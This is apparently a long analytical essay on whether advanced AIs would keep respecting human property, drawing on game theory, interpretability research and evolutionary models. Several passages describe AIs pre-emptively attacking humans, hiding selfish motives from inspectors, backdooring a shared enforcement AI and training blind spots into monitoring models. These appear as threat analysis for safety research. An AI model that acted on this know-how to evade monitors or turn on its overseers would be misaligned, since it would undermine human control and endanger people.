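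Programs that compare texts are also fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that two such programs will cheat each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cheats if it finds none. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two copies of this program will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

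A looser kind of reading might include humans. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short document in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model makes that choice by applying the dictator's document to the recipient's. In a tournament of nine strategies, the best one shared with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took the whole sum came last.

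People could write such a document for AIs to read. But every player in Glass's game is sometimes the dictator, so a promise to share is worth something to the reader. Humans with nothing to divide would always be recipients, so their promise would have no such value. A strategy called Chivalry would still protect them, because it treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. With Glass's payoffs, a player who is denied one share loses about as much as a dictator gains by robbing five harmless players. Robbery therefore becomes profitable once there are more than about five potential victims for every player that follows Chivalry. The strategy that came second in the tournament, just ahead of Chivalry, robs players who always share, on the grounds that they subsidise cheats.

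### Why bargains might still fail

Assadi doubts that AIs will come close to the ideal case. He points out that even fully rational parties can fail to agree because they have private information or can't commit to keeping a bargain. The political scientist James Fearon used the same two obstacles in 1995 to explain why rational states might fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a data centre worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. If both know that A would win 70 per cent of the time, fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so both prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80. But suppose A has found a secret flaw in B's defences that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent, while B thinks A's chance is 50. A now wants at least 80, but B will give up at most 60. A could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but B would then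 repair it.

An agent that both AIs trusted could inspect A's plans and announce only the odds. Assadi uses the term "treaty bot" for an AI that the parties build together to enforce an agreement. He thinks it could fail if one party hid a back door in it during construction, or if a less sophisticated party couldn't inspect it properly. Yudkowsky and Soares raise much the same inspection problem about humans, but it also affects weaker AIs. Those AIs might prefer public rules, since they could at least see when somebody broke them.

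He also argues that sharing source code would not make promises perfectly credible, because neural networks are "opaque even to themselves". An AI might share every number in its network without either side knowing what the AI will do next year.

In the interview with Filan, Assadi dismissed the idea of merging minds by averaging their networks, saying people discuss it because it sounds cool. His objection is weaker against a successor designed from scratch to serve two goals, since that needs no averaging. Assadi thought simulation would be more useful. Before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would defraud him. He thinks humans could take part, since developers could train a model on a person's data. But this would help AIs read humans without helping humans read AIs, and Duclaux and colleagues' theorem requires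 each side to be able to read the other.

If Assadi is right, AIs will still need rules, but those rules might not cover humans, because excluding humans takes much less coordination than replacing property altogether. AIs that couldn't trust one another with a data centre might still agree that humans own nothing. Assadi's argument therefore requires AIs to coordinate so badly that they depend on the inherited property system and can't even amend it at humans' expense.

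### How far AI systems can read one another now

AI systems already read ordinary code well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. By contrast, Glass recounts that in an open tournament in 2013, programs that tried to analyse their opponents did badly, and the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

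Proofs about programs are also becoming easier to produce. Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of a computer-checked version of their theory, which is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months.

In another of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, agents came to rely on experience even though they could read each other's code. Agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds, revising them after seeing the opponent's previous version. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less later, as the agents responded to how earlier rounds had gone. This fits Assadi's claim that the logic of property still applies as long as AIs predict one another from past behaviour. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) likewise found that the four most capable models it tested could stop checking a partner that had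 proved reliable, while two smaller ones mostly couldn't.

The neural network that writes the code is much harder to read. Researchers have begun to train language models to describe another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way matched or beat earlier methods at uncovering hidden information in tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to put activations into words and another to reconstruct them from those words. The more accurate the reconstruction, the better the description is assumed to be.

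Anthropic tested this method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, auditors found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. An AI that relied on the method before trusting a rival would still miss such a motive at least 85 per cent of the time. The descriptions also sometimes include invented details, and producing them for every step of a long task takes too much computation.

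The reader can also have blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to use a secret word internally without revealing it, and then trained other models to read their activations. For the models with the least secretive training, a reader trained on an ordinary model recovered the exact word 94 per cent of the time. Readers trained on a model that was hiding a different word recovered it 71 per cent of the time, and readers trained on one hiding the same word only 35 per cent. The word was still detectable inside these readers, but they had learned not to report it, though nobody had intended this. An AI that supplied training material for a jointly built inspector might be able to produce such a blind spot on purpose.

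But AIs may not need to read each other perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations in which eight kinds of program received partial information about their opponents. In simulations where programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent confident in the opponent, all the equilibria were mutual cheating when the information removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty. At 48 per cent, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete information. These programs are far simpler than neural networks, so the figures don't show how much AIs would need to know about each other, but they suggest that a small improvement in AIs' ability to read each other could suddenly increase cooperation.

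### When one AI outweighs the rest

None of these methods matters if one AI can defeat everybody else, because norms among AIs can't restrain it. The same is true of a group of copies that share a goal and are together more powerful than all others. Copies that all want the universe to contain more paperclips can act as a single agent, but copies that each want to have the largest bank account still need rules among themselves, because their goals conflict even though their networks are identical.

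Assadi told Filan that property rights can't solve this case. Even if people follow his advice, he puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 per cent, largely because one AI or a well-coordinated society of AIs might rapidly surpass the rest of the economy. He guesses the risk would be twice as high without property rights for AIs. He thought that one AI pulling ahead slowly and twenty rising fast together would both be worse than gradual progress by many AIs, but not as bad as a single AI rising fast.

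His view that such a takeoff is unlikely comes from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In the model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done on the software doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, but the AIs now work four times as fast, so it takes half as long and progress keeps accelerating. If r is one half, the software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, so each doubling of research takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress slows.

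In January 2026, Assadi thought the chance that r had recently exceeded 1 for AI was about even. He put the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent because recent AI progress had also relied on growing supplies of chips and outside data, which a takeoff driven by software alone would lack.

Some later evidence weakens this argument. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on eight AI research tasks, and that this efficiency had been doubling about every three months. A fixed stock of chips limits AIs less if they can learn more from each experiment. But Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per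 cent.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went much further in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and it gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts don't estimate r, and AI could replace researchers without causing an explosion. But they suggest the feedback loop could start sooner, and Assadi's 5 to 10 per cent now looks low.

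Fast progress makes any lead more valuable, though it doesn't have to leave one AI dominant. If the amount of work an AI can do doubles every year, a developer three months ahead has an AI that can do 19 per cent more work than its rivals' AIs. If it doubles every month, the same lead means eight times as much work. Speed also matters because Assadi relies on a long period in which AIs earn wages, own assets and come to depend on the existing law. AIs can't legally own property today, so if the AI Futures Project is right, lawmakers have very little time to start that period.

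### Amazon and the ice cream seller

Even with gradual progress, AIs might become far better than humans at working together. Assadi argues that this needn't be dangerous by comparing Amazon with the ice cream seller. He told Filan that the seller might study Amazon's corporate structure for ten years without understanding it, and his stall would still be safe. In Assadi's view, agents can take part in whatever forms of commerce they can understand, provided everyone started in the same property system.

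Filan suspects that AIs will develop some form of coordination as far beyond humans as language is beyond ants. Humans were the first species to build a technological civilisation, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had already found every major way of working together. Assadi replies that some useful AIs would probably be unable to coordinate this way either, and would object to a rule that excluded everyone who couldn't. That reply holds only if such AIs exist and the others need them.

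The comparison does show that unequal skill at coordination doesn't by itself lead to expropriation, but the seller's safety depends on much more than having started out in the same system as Amazon. Amazon is subject to a stronger government, and it has to act through people. Employees ordered to seize the stall could refuse, or testify in court. They, the judges and the police all own homes and savings under the same law as the seller. An AI company could give the order to copies of itself instead of relying on people.

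Amazon also has its own reasons to leave the stall alone. It relies on courts to enforce its contracts, and the stall is worth almost nothing to it. The first reason could also apply to AIs that still needed courts, and the second to AIs that were already much richer than humans.

The law doesn't guarantee the seller his livelihood, either. Amazon could offer the town more than he can afford for the sole right to sell food on the beach. He would keep his cart and his savings but have nowhere to sell. Humans could face the same problem if AIs outbid them for farmland and electricity, and those who owned neither would be at the greatest risk.

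## Are humans safe only while they have something to offer?

People who own neither farmland nor power stations could still buy food and electricity if AIs wanted to pay them for something. An AI that needed their work would also have its own reason to keep them alive, whatever rules it followed with other AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this idea as a series of games between two players, all humans and all AIs, and ask how the law changes each side's best strategy.

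### Why each side would strike first

An AI is legally the property of the company that owns it. If it pursues some goals of its own, the company will want to delete or retrain it, because a more obedient replacement is worth more. Courts and police would support the company. An AI that understands this has a reason to disable humans before they disable it. Whichever side attacks will attack as hard as possible, because a survivor might retaliate. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the payoffs below, which list the AIs' payoff first.

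| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

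One remedy is to give AIs a right not to be harmed. Suppose the law stops companies from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but still lets them make it work all day. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI then obeys because it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by rebelling. Humans keep exploiting it because they get 3,500 that way and would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. This peace would end if people became kinder and left the AI alone, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them.

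Small changes in the payoffs can also make such a peace impossible. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. But the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, and they would have only 3,999 to divide. AIs would also doubt that the right would last, because whatever they gain from it, humans lose. And if AIs were getting stronger, humans would be tempted to attack while they could still win.

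Salib and Goldstein discuss rights for AIs, but their reasoning also applies to a rule that only forbids AIs to harm humans. Under such a rule, the AIs give up whatever they could have taken and get nothing in return, so humans should doubt that the AIs will follow it.

### A long series of small bargains

Humans and AIs couldn't solve this by signing a contract not to attack each other, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But they could make small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein give such a deal, when no one enforces it, the same payoffs as the trade between A and B in the first example, so both sides cheat. If a court makes cheats pay what they owe plus the costs of the case, each side gets 2 when one cheats and 3 when both deliver, so both deliver. AIs would also need the right to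 own what they earn and to sue anyone who damages them or their property.

Each side gains only 3 from a round of trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue for many rounds if neither side attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001 from trade. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides do better to keep the peace.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but that isn't always true. With a discount factor of d per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000, so attacking is better however long the trade could last. More frequent trade makes the condition easier to meet. An AI that trades daily would have to value a payoff a year away at about 80 per cent of the same payoff today, compared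 with about 97 per cent for one that trades weekly.

An AI could also trade for years, keep its earnings and then attack. At each point, it will compare what it would gain by attacking with what it would gain from the remaining trade. If it doesn't discount future gains but knows when human labour will become worthless, it will attack once fewer than 1,667 rounds remain. Humans who foresaw this would want to attack first, so the peace would unravel from the end, as cooperation does in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed last round. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed last round. But an AI that could forecast progress in AI might have a good idea of when it would stop needing people.

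Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side wants peace only if it expects the other to want it too. If trade is worth 6,000, an AI does better by attacking if it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,100, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still exploit AIs safely, since giving up that advantage would be good evidence that humans intended to trade.

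They support their case with research on trade and conflict among people. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could hurt one another and might come to like one another, so the results don't show what trade would do for a powerless group among selfish agents.

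Another of their examples counts against their argument. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy Jewish merchants, seized their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. The victims' value to Portugal's economy didn't save them, because the Inquisition got their property while others bore most of the cost of the lost trade. Treating all AIs as one player hides this problem. An AI that robbed a person who worked for some other AI would lose little, so the employer or a norm among the AIs would have to stop it.

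### Paperclips by lawful means

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett begins his case for trade by considering AIs that are too weak to take over the world but have goals humans don't share. As long as their owners can switch them off at any time, these AIs have a reason to hide their goals or escape. Barnett thinks legal freedoms, such as the right to own property and make contracts, would let them pursue those goals openly.

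Like Assadi, Barnett uses the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and could buy them with its earnings. If it is about as capable as a human, theft or violence is a poor alternative, because the authorities might imprison it or switch it off, which would stop it from making paperclips. Barnett accepts that this argument doesn't apply to an AI that values stealing for its own sake, but he thinks few possible agents have goals like that.

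A reader objected that an AI with property could get even more paperclips by also secretly starting a pandemic. The reader imagined an AI that would double its wealth if certain humans died, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. The chance of detection would have to be above 50 per cent to deter it. Barnett replied that people could design the rules so that most agents would do better by obeying them. That is plausible while somebody can catch and punish offenders, but at first humans would have to do this. His argument shows that alien goals needn't lead to conflict, but it relies partly on human force.

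Barnett also cites Fearon's work on war to argue that agents with different goals can usually bargain instead of fighting. But how much each side gets from a bargain depends on what it could win by fighting. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, so humans with an even chance of winning the rest would accept no less than 40 per cent. If AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning, humans could expect only 4 per cent from fighting. A bargain might then leave them with little more than that, so they would keep their lives but lose most of their property.

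### When AIs are better at everything

If human labour became worthless, AIs might still buy land and other resources from people. Salib and Goldstein point out that this would protect humans only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. Their long-run case therefore depends on human labour keeping its value.

AIs may remain worse than people at some jobs, such as delicate manual work, for longer than expected. But even an AI that was better at every job might hire humans because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing her taxes herself would mean giving up $500 in legal fees.

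AIs can copy themselves, so they are more likely to be short of computer chips or energy than of time. Suppose a person takes a day to inspect some servers, and an AI could do it with an hour of computing on one chip. If that hour would otherwise earn the AI $20, it gains by hiring the person for anything less. Suppose also that food for one person costs $8 a day, because the land that grows it could earn that much if AIs covered it with solar panels. The person could then live on a wage between $8 and $20.

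If chips become so plentiful that an hour of computing earns only $5, the AI will pay the person at most $5. At a wage of $4, both still gain, since the AI saves $1 and the person earns $4 instead of nothing. But the person can't buy enough food on that wage. According to an article on AI from Econlib, an economics website, comparative advantage doesn't show how the benefits are distributed.

Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than not dealing with each other, but it doesn't show that trading is better than robbery. Someone who owned the land could eat what it grew or rent it out for $8 a day. An AI that could seize the land would gain that $8 a day and lose, at most, labour worth $5.

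High wages don't remove this danger. When an hour of computing earns $20 and the landowner's wage is $10, the AI profits by $10 a day, which is more than it would gain by taking the land. If the wage rises to $15, the profit falls to $5, and the AI would gain more by taking the land. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could become immensely wealthy through trade with AIs. But wealthier humans would be more tempting to rob, and their higher wages would leave the AIs with less profit to lose.

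Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI's incentive to trade with people depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips can compensate them with food and energy. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful AI would solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, leaving chips as the limit. But it might then build more chips until it ran short of energy again, or of land.

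Salib and Goldstein also suggest forbidding AIs from improving at jobs where humans have an advantage, and denying them a right to copy or improve themselves freely. Such rules might keep human labour valuable for longer, but AIs would gain by breaking them, so someone would need the power to enforce them. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that trade can restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human labour. They write that "[w]e are dead either way" if the first AIs are that powerful.

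An AI that did need human labour might still prefer not to pay for it. The games assume that an attack ends all exchange, but a victorious AI could force the survivors to work. People produce little when they expect theft, which gives the AI a reason to pay them, but that reason is weaker if it can watch each worker closely and punish those who slow down. Forced labourers would be protected only in the weak sense, and only as long as their work justified feeding them.

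### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, carrying glue into cracks or chasing insects off crops. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, which she guesses is more than the weight of crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and that $5 might be enough to hire them, whereas human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

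Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or that they will pay. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so the communication obstacle won't apply. Humans also wouldn't have to understand an AI's most advanced ideas to trade with it. People and ants would both gain if people could tell ants even just that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey.

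This undermines the analogy, but communication isn't enough to protect anyone. People can communicate fairly well with horses, and kept large numbers of them while horses were the cheapest way to pull a cart, but kept far fewer once engines did the work for less. Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that humans will then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people. She points out that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way. An AI would pay people to move only if that took fewer resources than removing them by force, and people who sold their last piece of land would have nothing left to sell.

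AIs might also find humans too slow to deal with, which is one reason Hendrycks expects them to prefer one another as partners. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, waiting an hour for an answer would be like waiting six weeks. The delay may not matter if the AI can do something else in the meantime, just as people order goods that take weeks to arrive. But if a chip that earns $20 an hour stands idle while a person spends a day repairing it, the AI loses $480. The first jobs that slow workers lose are therefore likely to be those that hold up other work, even if AIs understand the workers perfectly.

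### What trade adds to a norm

Guive Assadi recommends many of the same rights as Salib and Goldstein, but his argument doesn't depend on humans remaining useful. He argues that AIs would leave human property alone because they fear for their own, so people who produce nothing could live on their savings. If Assadi is right, a retired shareholder would be safe, though AIs' need for labour would give that person no protection. A skilled worker with no savings couldn't live off property, but might earn a living if AIs needed the work.

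Where both reasons apply, trade with humans can remove the AIs' incentive to abandon a protective norm together. In the earlier example, the norm was worth 100 to each AI, but each could get 140 if they all abandoned it and took 4 a period from humans. Suppose each AI also gains h a period from trading with humans, and loses that gain if it robs them. With the same discount factor of 0.9, protecting humans is then worth 100 + 10h. Once h reaches 4, the AIs no longer gain by abandoning the norm together, so humans are safe even if no AI would punish another for robbing them.

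Smaller gains from trade still help. If h is 3, robbing humans adds only 1 a period, so a risk of about 0.9 per cent a period that the AIs will turn on one another is enough to deter them, down from 4.4 per cent. As human labour loses its value, h falls towards zero and the risk needed to deter them rises back towards 4.4 per cent.

A long period of profitable trade could give AIs time to form a habit of respecting human property, but it would also make the strength of that habit hard to judge. If robbing humans had never been profitable, AIs would rarely have had reason to punish anyone for it. Nobody would know whether they were willing to punish such robbery until human labour was no longer worth buying.

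## Does natural selection among AIs favour protecting humans?

A habit of respecting human property could also spread without any AI calculating that the habit benefits it. If developers and users copy AIs with the habit more often than AIs without it, the habit will become common, whatever the AIs' reasons for it. Selection could just as easily remove it. Selection therefore helps determine the set of agents that game theory takes as given when it predicts their behaviour.

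### How selection could act on software

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and AI systems meet all three. Models differ in their abilities, developers base new ones on the code and training methods of old ones, and users drop those that serve them badly. Web browsers evolved similarly. Internet Explorer lost its users because it was slow and couldn't display many pages properly, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

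Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. He imagines some companies telling their AIs never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of AI has more options and will generally do better, so other companies copy it, even if nobody wanted AIs to become less honest.

Small disadvantages add up quickly because AI generations are short. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) counts one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. At three months to a year per cycle, a human generation spans 25 to 120 cycles. Suppose half of all AIs use 5 per cent of their resources to help humans and get nothing back, while the rest use everything to replicate. After 50 cycles, there are 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, helpers for every AI that doesn't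 help, so the helpers' share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent.

### Whom the usual sources of altruism reach

Evolution has also produced many animals that help others. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and sterile ants work all their lives for a queen. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for such behaviour and argues that most of them would lead AIs to help one another but not humans.

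Kinship explains the ants' behaviour. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same inherited behaviour. If help costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, relatedness must be above one third. Two copies of the same model have a relatedness of 1, but a human and an AI have a relatedness of 0, so no benefit to the human would be large enough for selection to favour helping. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and concludes that kinship would bias AIs against humans. But the rule favours an AI's own lineage rather than AIs in general, so AIs from a rival developer could be outsiders too, unless developers copied so much from one another that their lineages became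 related.

Direct reciprocity, in which an agent helps because it expects a favour in return, extends to humans only while they have something to offer, as in trade. Hendrycks compares humans who have little to offer to ravens, with which people rarely cooperate. Indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation, would extend to humans only if AIs thought better of an AI for treating humans well.

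Group selection can work against humans. Cooperative groups may defeat uncooperative ones, but the same competition rewards viciousness towards other groups. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to outcompete groups that include humans, unless the humans add something. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have described how humans might do so. According to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, they suggest that humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information, so that the two evolved as one interdependent system. Selection between such systems would favour keeping the humans healthy, but only until AIs could build data centres and power stations by themselves.

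More intelligent AIs might also become more moral. Hendrycks argues that this would make humans safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible might replace humans with AIs, because humans take up too much space and energy. Besides, an AI that spared humans out of moral conviction would not be self-interested.

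Hendrycks has more hope for incentives during training and for an artificial conscience, a module that blocks unacceptable actions, but developers would have to provide both. He thinks the best defence against selfish AIs may be what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which weaker individuals band together to stop a strong one from ruling them. Cooperating AIs could restrain a power-seeking AI in this way, much as Grace's majority sides with the victim, but Hendrycks warns that they could also collude against humans. He therefore wants them to depend on humans, perhaps because programmers have made human wellbeing essential for them to function. He concedes that AIs may eventually evolve to get around such a requirement, since they would replicate more efficiently without it.

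### Favouring one's own group

Parochial cooperation combines help within a group with indifference or hostility towards outsiders. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod showed in 2006 that it can evolve under simple conditions. In their computer model, agents live on a grid and have one of four colours. Each agent inherits one rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Helping lowers the giver's chance of reproducing in that period by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. The agents remember nothing, so they can't return favours or build reputations. In the simulations, about three quarters of the agents came to help only their own colour, compared with the quarter expected if the rules were distributed at random.

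The colours are arbitrary, but offspring appear next to their parents and usually inherit their colour, so a neighbour of the same colour is likely to be a relative that follows the same rules. An agent that helps only its own colour therefore mostly helps other helpers, while an agent that helps everyone also helps strangers that give nothing back.

An AI's name or developer could play the role that colour plays in this model. AIs would then divide by lineage, and both humans and rival AIs would be outsiders. This fits Assadi's doubt that the split would fall between AIs and humans, but humans would be no safer, because each lineage would still exclude them. However, agents in this model only withhold help from outsiders and don't attack them, so humans who still had their own farms and power stations could manage without that help.

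Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles added war in a 2007 model. Their agents inherit two traits, which determine whether they are altruistic or selfish and whether they are parochial or tolerant. Altruists benefit their own group at a loss to themselves. Parochial agents are hostile to other groups, while tolerant ones gain from peaceful exchange with them. Hostile groups may go to war, and parochial altruists do the fighting. The group with more of them tends to win, and its offspring replace members of the losing group. Neither altruism nor parochialism would have lasted alone, because altruists lose by helping others and parochial agents miss the gains from exchange. Together the two traits could spread by winning wars. The simulated populations spent most of their time either tolerant and selfish, with few wars, or parochial and altruistic, with many.

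Humans with nothing to trade would have reason to fear both the peaceful and the warlike conditions in Choi and Bowles's model. In the peaceful condition, tolerance survives because groups benefit from exchange with outsiders, and AIs would gain nothing by tolerating such humans. In the warlike condition, groups expand at the expense of weaker ones, and humans would be the weakest. However, Choi and Bowles chose their assumptions to fit foragers around the end of the last ice age, and AIs may be able to settle disputes with smaller losses. Researchers can test present agents for bias towards their own kind, but the results would reflect only their training so far, and long competition may produce different behaviour.

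### Wild animals or livestock?

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that it must produce selfish AIs. Dogs have met the same conditions for thousands of years, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided which GPT models to build and release, so GPT-5 isn't the offspring of a GPT-4 that competed in the wild. If people weed out AIs that show signs of selfishness or deceit, selection works against those traits.

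Market competition needn't change this. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Boudry and Friederich mention Pan Am, whose security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers care because their own lives are at risk. A company may be satisfied with an AI that cheats strangers on its behalf, so most of the pressure for safety would have to come from regulators or courts.

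Boudry and Friederich also say that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily a safe one, since armies could breed AIs to be lethal, just as breeders have produced fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, could gravely endanger people. They add that AIs might then plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This may be no better for humans, because an AI that bred other AIs would presumably want them to obey it, and they could do so while harming humans.

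Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They doubt that breeders would stay in control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them, such as milk yield, but developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may make them harder to control. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that a truly Darwinian scenario is further away than the three researchers suggest.

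A breeder can also select for the wrong thing. An AI might hide its selfishness to survive inspection, but Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI must already be selfish, and they see no compelling reason why selfishness would build up over many generations without the designers noticing. Lo and Zhao describe how harsh penalties could favour hidden selfishness. In their example, really helping humans slows an AI's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent, and replicating where humans can't see by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one AI in ten, except that they always believe the fakers. If the penalty removes less than about 12 per cent of an AI's growth, AIs that ignore the inspectors grow fastest. Between about 12 and 56 per cent, real helpers do. Above that, fakers do, because inspectors sometimes punish real helpers by mistake. With a 90 per cent penalty, real helpers keep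 about 82 per cent of their potential growth and fakers keep 85 per cent.

Breeding is therefore a reason for hope as long as humans choose which AIs to copy and can tell good behaviour from a good imitation of it. Because it relies on human control, it doesn't show how AIs would treat humans who had lost that control.

### Repairs as a reward for helping

Lo and Zhao's main model covers an intermediate case where humans no longer decide which AIs replicate, but AIs may still need humans after a breakdown. A lineage consists of many instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. In each cycle, an instance either provides a service to humans, such as public health work, or spends all its resources on replicating. Lo and Zhao call the first choice "aligned", but they define it by what the AI does, so an AI that doesn't care about humans could make it.

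Instances of a lineage share weights, data and hardware, so one failure can hit them all. After a failure, the lineage can restore some instances itself. Humans restore others and try to favour those that have helped them. The model uses these symbols:

- p is the chance of a shared failure in any one cycle.
- c is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping.
- s is the chance that humans restore an instance that helped. They restore one that didn't help with a chance of 1 − s.
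- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two chances. It is 1 if humans always pick out the helpers and 0 if they choose blindly.
- hH is the number of instances that each human repair carries into the next cycle.
- hA is the number that the lineage carries over by its own efforts for each instance it had.
- m is the number of new instances that a non-helping instance can pay for in a normal cycle.
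- f is the share of the lineage's instances that help. The lineage passes this share on to the next cycle.

After a failure, the lineage keeps (1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH instances for each one it had before. In a normal cycle, it grows by a factor of m(1 − f·c). More helpers therefore mean slower growth in normal cycles and smaller losses in bad ones. Because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, a single near-total loss can wipe out the gains of many good cycles. The lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

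p·log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p)·log[m(1 − f·c)]

At the best value of f, a slight increase in helping gains as much in failures as it loses in normal cycles:

p·r·hH / [(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] = (1 − p)·c / (1 − f·c)

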